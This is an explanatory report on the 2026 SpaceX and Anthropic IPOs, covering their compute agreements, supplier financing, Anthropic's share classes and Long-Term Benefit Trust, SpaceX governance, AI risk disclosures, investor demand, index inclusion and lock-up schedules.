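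| Terms reported in | Monthly payment at full capacity | Maximum or expected total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $1.25 billion | At least $42.5 billion |
| September 2026 | Not reported | Up to $84.5 billion |
| October 2026 | About $3.1 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |

The first two totals come from Reuters reporting, as summarised in IT之家's Chinese news article *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Anthropic expected to have all the capacity by December 2026, when the $3.1 billion rate would begin.

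Anthropic is unlikely to owe the full $120.5 billion if it decides to leave the two agreements. Either company can give 90 days' notice on the first from January 2027 and on the second from March, so both could be over by the end of May. Anthropic would pay at most about $18.6 billion between December and May.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that the short notice period was SpaceX's idea. SpaceX described the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity. A short contract also lets the company take the chips back if it wants them for Grok.

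At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. If Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month in the third quarter and SpaceX's other revenue has not changed since, Anthropic's payments will soon make up about 46% of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX would need years to earn back what it has spent on the chips and buildings, far longer than the notice period.

SpaceX can also end the deal. If it did so in spring 2027, Anthropic could have to return to the expensive short-term market, because much of the capacity it has booked elsewhere arrives later.

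Investors who own shares in both companies are less diversified than they might think. Some of the money investors paid for Anthropic shares in November will become SpaceX's revenue, and a fall in demand for Claude would hurt both companies.

### When suppliers are also investors

All seven buyers in Anthropic's private placement supply either Anthropic or the wider chip industry. Two of them, Google and Microsoft, also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or for their products, as does Amazon, so money moves in both directions between these companies and Anthropic.

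In the clearest case of circular financing, Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has offered to lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash.

Suppose Broadcom lends Anthropic $1 on these terms, and Anthropic uses it to pay Broadcom rent. Broadcom has its dollar again, some income from the lease and a loan to collect. Anthropic has the use of the chips and a debt that would grow to $1.54 in five years. No money has yet come from outside the two companies, and Broadcom will have supplied the chips for nothing unless Anthropic's customers or new investors provide the cash to repay the loan.

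A purchase of shares can work in a similar way, except that Anthropic has nothing to repay. If Google pays $1 for shares and Anthropic spends it on Google's cloud, Google gets its $1 back, records $1 of revenue and owns $1 of Anthropic shares, but it has to pay to run the computers. Google could have traded computing directly for the shares, with much the same result, but that would have looked less like an ordinary sale.

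Critics of circular financing say it makes demand look stronger than it is. The supplier reports sales that its own money helped pay for, and investors may treat those sales as evidence that independent customers want more AI. Some of Amazon's financing closely fits this criticism. Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion more, available in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon.

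The same deals can also raise a supplier's profits by increasing the value of the shares it holds in its customer. Amazon booked $16.8 billion from its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of September it valued its stake at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Adding it Up*.

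The usual reply is that suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. The supplier knows the product and can often take it back if the customer stops paying. Anthropic also does use the chips. But suppliers can lose a lot of money when many customers fail at once, as makers of telecoms equipment did around 2000 after lending heavily to new network companies that went bankrupt.

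The size of the loop matters more than its existence. The suppliers have invested or offered roughly $110 billion in 2026, including Broadcom's loans and the placement. That is about an eighth of Anthropic's commitments, so even if the suppliers paid all of it, most of the money would come from elsewhere. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was well above its compute bill. Some of that revenue came from the suppliers, but they are unlikely to account for most of it because Anthropic has many other large customers.

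The criticism is more convincing for future sales than for present ones. Anthropic accounts for about 19% of the $578 billion of orders that Amazon's cloud business has yet to fulfil. Anthropic's orders are less firm than they look, because payment depends on a company that Amazon partly owns and has offered to finance further.

Outsiders cannot easily measure the whole loop, because the companies often do not name each other. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships. Both companies named each other in only four. Google's parent company, Alphabet, refers to a customer with $20 billion of promised funding only as "a private company".

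## Who controls the companies now, and does listing change how they handle AI risk?

People who bought shares in the two IPOs got a claim on future profits but almost no say over either company. The shares sold in SpaceX's IPO carry about 1% of its votes, and those sold in Anthropic's carry roughly 7% of the general vote, which decides most shareholder questions. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, while seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust share control of Anthropic. If listing changes how the companies handle AI risk, the change will probably come through money, staff and publicity, because public shareholders cannot outvote the people in charge.

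### Anthropic's five classes of shares

The table is based on the cover of Anthropic's amended prospectus, with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One vote a share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
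| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares exist, so Anthropic can sell more stock without reducing the founders' voting power. Anthropic told investors that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and still control the vote.

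For now, the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. If there are about 7.6 billion Class A shares in total, these holdings add about 11 percentage points to the founders' share of the general vote, bringing it to roughly 61%.

Seven founders jointly control the Class F share: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic left Mann out but said it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder. If a majority of the seven cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders could decide the result. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

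Founder control of this kind is common, unlike Anthropic's Trust. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed slightly. This doesn't show that founder control improves results, because founders of the most sought-after companies are best placed to demand it.

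### Electing directors

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three, as Zinner reports from the final prospectus. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they can choose those three if they agree among themselves, but this share gives them no vote on the Trust's four.

The IPO took formal power away from private investors. Before it, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Issuing some new shares without that director's approval also triggered protections against dilution. The general vote now fills all three board seats outside the Trust's control. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes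 were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure.

The Trust can appoint a majority of the board, but one of its four seats had been empty since May. As a result, its appointees held only three of the six occupied seats in late October, shortly before the listing. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive generally had the casting vote in a tie. The Trust's appointees will not have a majority until it fills the empty seat.

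The Trust has five positions, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other three trustees are the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

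Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company, which removes an obvious reason to favour profit over safety. But trustees with no financial interest can still defer to management, and Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Mowshowitz worries instead that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four current trustees is known mainly for AI safety research, so they probably depend on staff or outside experts to judge technical risks.

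### Selling the company

Suppose a large technology company offers to buy Anthropic at well above the market price. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a merger normally needs the approval of the board and then a majority of the shareholders' votes. If the Trust has filled all its seats, its four directors can reject the offer. If they accept it, the founders can still defeat it in the shareholder vote. Amazon and Google, which together own more than a quarter of the company, would have no ordinary vote on the deal.

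The bidder could not bypass the board by buying shares on the market. Even if it bought every Class A share, including the founders' own, it would have only 49.9% of the general vote. It could choose directors only if the founders were deadlocked, and then only for three seats.

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who decide to sell control must generally seek the best price they can get. Anthropic's directors would not have to decide on price alone, because they can also weigh what the buyer would do with the company's models. The charter in force before the IPO required Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain events, such as the transfer of a majority of Anthropic's shares or of a sufficiently capable model. Loops presumes this was meant to give the Trust time to act through its directors.

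### Changing or overruling the Trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. The best-documented way they could do this involves one of the Trust's four board seats.

When the Trust chooses a "designated" director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the question to a staff vote. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes this as a check on the Trust. It affects only one of the seven seats, but that seat decides who has a majority, because the Trust freely fills three of the others and the general vote fills the remaining three.

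If the founders, the committee and the staff all opposed the Trust's candidate, they could keep that person off the board. Each side would then have three directors until the Trust found a candidate the others accepted. If the listed company has kept the old rule on ties, Dario Amodei would break them during that time, unless he had a conflict of interest. This arrangement lets the founders and staff block the Trust's majority, but does not by itself let them choose the seventh director.

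Staff might not side with the founders. Many joined because of Anthropic's stated mission, and a staff vote could protect a cautious director whom the Trust wanted to remove. But staff also own shares and options, which gives them a financial interest that the trustees lack.

It is harder to tell whether shareholders could abolish the Trust. In October, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting its special share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an older charter that set one of the thresholds relating to the Trust at 85% of the general voting power. Loops thought the separate agreement governing the Trust probably let a large majority of shareholders dissolve it, but that agreement was not public at the time.

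Stokel-Walker reports that changing the current structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. Mowshowitz's claim is therefore better evidence that the Trust can lose an important dispute than that the founders could easily get rid of the Trust.

### What does public benefit status require?

Anthropic is set to be the most valuable public benefit corporation, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

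The law does not rank the three or say how much profit the company should give up for safety. Directors meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no personal conflict of interest, and reach a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board could meet that standard whether it delayed a model because of a credible safety concern or released the same model after considering the risks.

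Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, the claimants must together own 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 3 December, $2 million was about 16,700 shares. Someone with $10,000 of stock would need 199 investors with the same amount to join the case. Pension funds could easily meet the threshold, but they would still have to show that the directors had failed a test that is very easy to pass.

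A person harmed by an AI model cannot use this rule to enforce Anthropic's public purpose unless they own enough shares, though they might have an ordinary legal claim for the harm itself. Delaware also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public benefit, but does not require an outside auditor to check the report.

Public benefit status protects directors who choose caution but does little to restrain directors who prefer speed. According to 凤凰网, the status shields the board from lawsuits by investors angry about safety decisions. Investors could still sue under securities law if Anthropic misled them about a model's safety or release date.

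### Musk's control of SpaceX

SpaceX has no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust, and Musk kept about 82% of the votes after the IPO, mostly through ten-vote Class B shares. The National Law Review (2026) gives 85.1%, which matches the figure disclosed before the sale. It also notes that the arrangement has no "sunset", a date or event that would end it. Musk is chief executive, chief technology officer and chair. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chair, and he controls their vote, so he can't be removed from either post without his agreement.

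Both companies count as "controlled companies" under stock exchange rules, which exempts them from some requirements for independent directors. According to a letter of objection reported by Fortune (2026), Musk could run SpaceX without a majority-independent board or independent committees for pay and nominations. The exemption matters less at Anthropic as long as the Trust uses its power to appoint independent directors.

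SpaceX also restricts shareholders' lawsuits. It is incorporated in Texas, where the law protects directors and officers from liability unless a claimant shows fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act outside the company's powers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) reports that the company's bylaws also bar class actions and jury trials and send many disputes to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides the case instead of a court.

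The ban on class actions matters most to small investors. Someone who loses $2,000 because of a misleading statement cannot sensibly pay for a case alone, whereas a class action lets thousands of such people share the same lawyers. Arbitration can be quicker and can discourage weak claims, which helps the company's other shareholders, who indirectly pay for its legal defence. But these rules also discourage strong claims when each investor's loss is small.

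A shareholder can also bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. SpaceX requires the claimant to own at least 3% of its shares. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* put that stake at about $37 billion, using the company's value after the xAI merger. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* put it at about $53 billion, using the IPO valuation. Deminor funds shareholder litigation, so it has an interest in the subject, but its arithmetic is right. At the offer price, a claimant would need about 395 million shares, or 62% of the shares SpaceX sold in its IPO.

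Pension fund officials quoted by Deminor thought probably only Musk could meet the requirement. Shareholders might be able to combine their stakes, but they would need to be very large institutions.

The National Law Review partly blames a governance backlash for a fall of more than 20% in SpaceX's share price between 16 and 23 June. This is weak evidence that investors penalised the company for its governance rules, because the main terms had been public since May and the shares had first risen to 67% above the offer price. The article also mentions analysts' caution and financial pressure.

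### What did the companies tell investors about AI risk?

SpaceX's warning about orbital data centres concerned financial risk to its investors, while Anthropic's prospectus also covers risks to everyone else. Lichtenberg notes that it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", an unusual phrase for a company selling shares.

Anthropic added a more specific warning when it amended the prospectus on 2 November. Rijo reports that, according to the company, internal estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy is Anthropic's own rules linking safety measures to what its models can do. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and reaching it would trigger additional safety rules.

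The danger is that AI could speed up the research that produces more capable AI, leaving people less time to test each new model. But Anthropic is trying to speed up this research. Mowshowitz describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. Investors could read the November warning as a reason to worry or as a sign that the plan was working.

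Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argues that the prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot". He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it understated how much it would be willing to pay for safety.

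Part of this criticism is about emphasis, since Mowshowitz accepts that the risk appears in the document. His review came out five days before Anthropic added the warning about accelerated research. The warning partly addresses his complaint, because in it Anthropic names a threshold and says it may be close to it. But Anthropic does not say there what it would give up if the risk became serious, so that part of his complaint remains unanswered.

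Anthropic can point to the prospectus cover, where it states its public purpose and explains the Trust before most of the financial information. In its older account of the Trust, it said it wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit when its decisions would have consequences "far beyond Anthropic". A prospectus is also an odd place for a full theory of AI risk. Lawyers write it partly to protect the company from claims that it hid something, and Mowshowitz himself calls most of these documents repetitive boilerplate. Still, few other documents available to investors and the public expose the company to the same legal risk if they are misleading.

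Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will accept "embedded evaluators", outside testers who work inside the company, even if other companies do not. It would join the rest of "Pacing the Frontier", a proposal to limit how quickly the most capable models advance, only if the whole industry did.

The argument for waiting until rivals also slow down is that a company that slows alone may lose customers, staff and influence to less careful ones, leaving the total risk the same or higher. The objection is that every company can use this reasoning, in which case none will go first. The main disagreement is over whether one company's restraint would change its rivals' behaviour, which cannot be determined from the prospectus.

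Anthropic can oppose a general slowdown that it would undertake alone and still postpone a single model's release until it has fixed a fault. But the longer the delay lasts, the harder it is to distinguish from a general slowdown.

### What if Anthropic delays a profitable model?

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready to sell, and its safety team finds that the model sometimes helps users carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Management delays the release by six months. A rival releases a similar model, and Anthropic's share price falls from $100 to $80. Its existing shares are now worth about $267 billion less in total, though Anthropic has not lost that amount in cash.

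| Who might object | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | Sell, complain publicly, vote or sue | They cannot outvote united founders, and the legal test favours the board |
| Amazon, Google and other Class N holders | Use their rights under supply and financing contracts | They have no ordinary vote |
| Staff | Complain, leave or vote on limited matters | They have no general vote through their Class E shares |
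| Founders | Use the general vote to replace up to three directors | They cannot directly remove the Trust's directors |
| The Trust | Replace up to four directors | It cannot manage the company itself |

Public shareholders have the most obvious complaint but very little formal power. If they sued over how the board balanced competing interests, the board could answer that it had acted on a credible warning. They would have a better case if executives had known about the delay but told investors the release was on schedule.

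The suppliers have more practical influence, because Anthropic depends on them for computing capacity, chips and financing. Zinner points out that their contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but adds that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. In this example, a supplier could not cancel a binding contract just because it disliked the delay, but it could offer worse terms when Anthropic next needed capacity or money.

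Staff may have more influence than their limited votes give them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors helped to bring him back four days later, and most of the directors responsible then left. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without its staff. An independent review found that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, so the case is better evidence of staff power than of how a safety dispute would end.

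The structure gives Anthropic's managers considerable freedom to delay a model if the founders and the Trust support them. It would be less effective if they disagreed, for example if management wanted to release the model and the Trust wanted to stop it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report in German, says the Trust can stop company decisions. That overstates the Trust's power if it means a direct veto. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies trustees authority over strategy and daily management.

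The Trust would have to persuade its directors to intervene or replace them with people who would. That could take longer than a release decision, and a dispute over the designated seat could add a staff vote to the process. The directors would also need to know about the danger in time to act. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

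OpenAI's rules are clearer about who can stop a release. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company. But OpenAI's chief executive, or someone designated in his place, normally decides whether a model is safe enough, so the committee has to choose to intervene. Anthropic's Trust is less tied to the company's finances than many boards are, but OpenAI's committee has more direct power to stop a release.

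At SpaceX, Musk could hold back a Grok model even if the share price fell. He could also insist on releasing it, and public shareholders would have no realistic way to remove him. Whether the model was released would depend mainly on his judgement, the company's staff and the law.

### Does listing add pressure or accountability?

*Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune article published the day Anthropic submitted its confidential draft, reported a warning that Wall Street could "veto" Anthropic's safety mission. The share structure Anthropic later published makes a veto by vote very unlikely, but investors can still make caution expensive, which is the stronger version of the argument.

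A listed US company publishes its results every quarter. If Anthropic delayed a model, its results might show slower growth within a few months, but they would not show any accidents the delay had prevented. Executives who expect a poor quarter may therefore be tempted to release a model early or cut back on testing.

The pressure is greater because Anthropic will probably need more money for its compute commitments. At $120 a share, it could raise $50 billion by selling about 417 million shares. If a delay reduced the price to $84, it would need to sell about 595 million, or 43% more. Existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company, and staff awards would be worth less. The founders would keep their 50.1%, but Anthropic would still need the money.

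Some of this pressure predates the listing, because Anthropic already had demanding customers, rivals and private investors. Mowshowitz reports that while the company was still private, its value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter results. He thought the fall was small because people already knew that its models had lost ground to competitors'. A safety delay could also cause a bad quarter, and investors were already watching for bad quarters before the listing.

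The founders' votes also let them accept a low share price for longer than executives whom shareholders can dismiss, if they believe a delay is right. The Irish Times expected Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the IPO to put more pressure on the company's governance. That pressure can exist even if shareholders cannot dismiss the founders, because the company could still run short of cash or lose staff.

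The best argument that listing could improve safety is that it makes companies disclose more. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because companies are "not required to make very much public". To list, Anthropic had to publish its accounts, describe its share classes and name major risks. Outsiders can now compare its safety statements with what it spends, whom it depends on and who can remove its directors.

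The November warning, for example, lets investors ask in later quarters whether Anthropic reached the threshold and what it did next. If the company falsely claimed to have taken certain precautions, it could face action from the SEC as well as investors. A private company can also commit fraud by misleading its investors, but far fewer people usually see its statements.

These rules serve investors, whose interests only partly overlap with public safety. A danger that could cost Anthropic $20 billion is clearly important to shareholders, but one that would mostly harm other people might receive less attention if it was unlikely to affect profits. Companies can also meet much of the requirement with broad warnings that something might go wrong, which give outsiders little idea of how likely that is. Fear of lawsuits may even make executives less frank about uncertain dangers.

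Disclosure works best when someone can act on it. Anthropic's Trust could use the information to question or replace directors, and regulators could use it at either company. SpaceX shareholders can read the same kind of quarterly report and sell their shares, but arbitration, the ban on class actions and the 3% threshold leave them with fewer other ways to respond.

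## Do the listings show strong demand for AI shares, or a bubble?

The listings could show both strong demand and a bubble. In a bubble, strong demand pushes a price well above what future profits can justify, usually because buyers expect to sell to someone else for more. There is good evidence that many investors wanted these shares, but much less evidence on whether future profits will justify the prices they paid.

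### What do $400 billion of orders mean?

Institutional investors ordered about $400 billion of Anthropic shares before the company set its price, according to a CNBC report that Stanciuc summarises. CNBC's sources were unnamed people familiar with the deal. The public offering was $81.3 billion at pricing, and Lee reports that about a fifth went to individuals. That left about $65 billion for institutions, which had ordered about six times that amount.

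Investors often ask for more shares than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order. A fund that wants $100 million of shares and expects to get a sixth of its order will ask for $600 million. If every fund does the same, the banks collect orders for six times the shares on offer, even though the funds together want exactly what is available. Placing an order costs nothing, so the main restraint is that a fund may receive its whole order if other investors lose interest.

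Trading in the following days suggests that many of the orders were inflated. Institutions ordered $400 billion of shares at $83, and more than $300 billion of those orders went unfilled. Within a week they could buy the shares for less than $83 on the exchange, yet the price still fell as low as $73.85. Some had probably changed their minds, because other AI shares were falling too, but a large part of the $400 billion was probably never real demand at that price.

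Demand was still strong enough for Anthropic to sell 19% more shares than planned at a price above its range. NPR reported that Brad Gerstner, chief executive of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, told a conference that his firm had asked for $5 billion of shares. He said it was the largest request in Altimeter's 20-year history. Eighty requests of that size would make up the whole $400 billion. Altimeter was an early investor in Anthropic, so Gerstner had an interest in a successful sale.

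Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch, about three-quarters as many as were sold in the IPO. Some buyers who paid the offer price probably sold within hours to take the first-day gain. The volume doesn't show how many did, because the same share can trade several times in a day and some staff could also sell.

The best evidence of demand for SpaceX shares is their 19% gain on the first day, although by August they were trading below the offer price.

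### How many buyers were small or foreign?

Anthropic's banks sold shares to individuals through the US brokers E*Trade, Schwab, SoFi and Fidelity. A fifth of the offering at pricing was about 196 million shares, worth $16 billion. SpaceX's European prospectus for small investors covered up to a tenth of its offering. The companies and their banks decide how many shares to set aside, so these percentages are a better measure of small investors' access to the shares than of their demand for them.

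Most individuals had to wait until trading began to buy shares. Lee, writing for Korean readers, points out that the gains since the IPO reported in headlines apply only to people who paid the offer price. Someone who bought Anthropic at the opening price of $111.50 had lost 26% by the close on 25 November, compared with 0.3% for someone who had paid $83.

SpaceX offered its shares to the public in several countries besides the United States, and Anthropic sold some in Japan, but this doesn't show how much people in those countries bought. The buyers we can identify were mostly American. Six of the seven companies in Anthropic's private placement are based in the United States, and they supplied $25.5 billion of the $26 billion. The institutions that bought most of the public offering may have been more international, and American funds also invest money for foreign clients.

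Ownership will spread to more countries as index funds buy the shares. MSCI, whose indexes many international funds follow, added Anthropic on 30 November, so a pension saver in Norway or Japan may now own a little of the company without having chosen to invest in AI.

### Index funds must buy whatever they think of the price

An index fund holds the shares in an index in roughly the same proportions as the index does. When a company joins the index, the fund has to buy its shares, whatever the manager thinks of the company, and sell a little of everything else.

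Nasdaq runs both the exchange where the two companies listed and the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the exchange's largest non-financial companies. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track this index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026).

New companies used to wait at least three months to join the Nasdaq-100. Nasdaq (2026) consulted investors on faster entry in February, announced its decision on 30 March and changed the rules on 1 May, six weeks before SpaceX listed. A new company that ranks among the 40 largest can now join after 15 trading days. Nasdaq also dropped its 10% minimum for free float, the proportion of a company's listed shares that investors can trade freely. SpaceX sold the public about 8.6% of its Class A shares, so the old minimum would probably have kept it out.

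*AI* (Parekh, 2026), an essay in a technology newsletter, compares index funds to geese force-fed for foie gras. It also repeats a report that SpaceX would choose Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange only if it got early entry to the index. If the report is true, Nasdaq had a commercial reason to favour the change, whatever its merits for investors.

Nasdaq justifies the change by saying that companies now stay private for longer and are much larger when they list, so an index of the biggest companies would be out of date without them. Professional investors mostly agreed, according to Nasdaq's (2026) summary of responses. Several individuals objected that money from index funds could flow into "unproven or overvalued securities". Nasdaq noted that their submissions were nearly identical, which suggests an organised campaign but does not answer the objection.

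Nasdaq also limited how much of a new company the funds must buy. It normally sets a company's weight in the index by the value of all its listed shares. Under the new rules, that weight can be based on no more than three times the value of the free float. Nasdaq (2026) gives the example of a $1 trillion company that has sold 6% of its shares:

1. The free float is worth $60 billion, so the index counts the company as worth $180 billion.
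2. That was about 1% of the Nasdaq-100 in March 2026.
3. Funds with $600 billion tracking the index would put 1% of their money, or $6 billion, into the company.
4. They would therefore buy a tenth of the shares available to the public.

The rules require the funds to buy Anthropic's shares sooner, but they reduce the first purchase. The public bought about 15% of Anthropic's Class A shares, which would have passed the old 10% test and required the funds to count all the Class A shares. With the limit, the funds count fewer than half.

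| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Began trading | 12 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Nasdaq-100 entry | 7 July 2026 | 21 December 2026 |
| Estimated purchases by Nasdaq-100 funds | About $8.5 billion | $4.6 billion to more than $12 billion |
| Earliest possible S&P 500 entry | June 2027 | November 2027 |

Anthropic's wait is longer because Nasdaq combined its entry with the index's annual reshuffle, which fell close to it. Two days before the shares began trading, Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) correctly predicted the entry date. It also predicted that Anthropic would join the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, on 11 December.

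Estimates of the purchases vary. JPMorgan expects more than $12 billion, according to Parekh, while Inquisitr cites estimates of about $6 billion. *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) gives a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of $4.6 billion. Nasdaq's example supports the highest figure. A tenth of the 1.127 billion shares sold to the public is about 113 million, worth $13.5 billion at the early December price of about $120 and still $9.4 billion at the offer price. The same method gives $8.6 billion for SpaceX at its offer price, almost the same as Parekh's figure for SpaceX.

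These purchases do not guarantee a higher price. InfoQuest's *หุ้น Anthropic จ่อเข้า Nasdaq 100 วันที่ 21 ธ.ค. นี้* (2026) reports that SpaceX's shares fell almost 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100. Traders know the date in advance, so they can buy early and then sell to the funds. Parekh says Anthropic's shares rose 8% on 3 December on news of its entry. But according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), Nasdaq did not announce the decision until late that evening, so traders were either anticipating it or buying for other reasons.

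Neither company can join the S&P 500 yet. A new company must first trade for 12 months, have a free float of at least 10%, and report a profit for both the latest quarter and the latest four quarters combined. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered easier rules for very large companies but rejected them on 4 June, eight days before SpaceX began trading. Nasdaq and FTSE Russell, by contrast, had adopted faster entry (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

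The profit test could keep Anthropic out even if its business is profitable. When its share price rises, Anthropic has to record losses on the notes that Amazon can convert into shares, so a successful year on the stock market could make it fail the test.

### Lock-ups will release billions of Anthropic shares

Anthropic considered lock-ups longer than the usual 180 days, according to The Standard's August report *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* (2026). The final schedule starts releasing shares much earlier than usual and ends later. The first large release comes 26 days after trading began, and the last is due in November 2027.

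The table combines the dates MarketWatch took from the prospectus with the May release Lee reports. The figures are maximums, and the running total includes the shares sold in the IPO.

| Date | Shares that become free to sell | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 1.13 billion from the IPO and 315 million held by staff and others | 1.44 billion |
| 15 December | 303 million | 1.75 billion |
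| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion |
| 19 January | 353 million | 2.40 billion |
| 2 February | 353 million | 2.75 billion |
| Two trading days after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 17 May, or earlier if first-quarter results allow | 3.0 billion | At least 7.5 billion |

The 315 million shares in the first row belonged to directors, officers, current and former employees, and consultants, but not the founders. These holders could sell from the first day, so the supply of tradable shares was up to 28% larger than the IPO alone provided.

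The fund manager Michael Kramer argued in MarketWatch on 20 November that the release of locked-up shares could hold down Anthropic's share price for a year. The lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that options, staff awards and notes could create. Up to 303 million of them can be sold from six days before Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100. At $120 each, those shares would be worth about $36 billion, nearly three times what index funds are likely to buy.

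The counterargument is that the schedule is public, so the price should already reflect much of the extra supply. Many holders will also keep their shares.

Past evidence suggests that the end of a lock-up has a small effect on share prices on average. In 2001 the finance researchers Laura Field and Gordon Hanka published a study of 1,948 lock-ups at US companies that listed between 1988 and 1997. Share prices fell about 1.5% more than expected over the three days around the end of a lock-up, and trading volume rose permanently by about 40%. The price fall was larger at companies with venture capital backing, which both SpaceX and Anthropic had.

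The effect of a lock-up ending can be hard to predict for a single company. Facebook's shares lost more than half their value in the four months after its 2012 IPO, as the first lock-ups ended. But they rose almost 13% on 14 November that year, when its largest lock-up expiry freed about 800 million shares for sale.

Anthropic's price rose by more than a third in the two weeks after Kramer's article. The rise does not refute the argument, because none of the later releases had happened yet.

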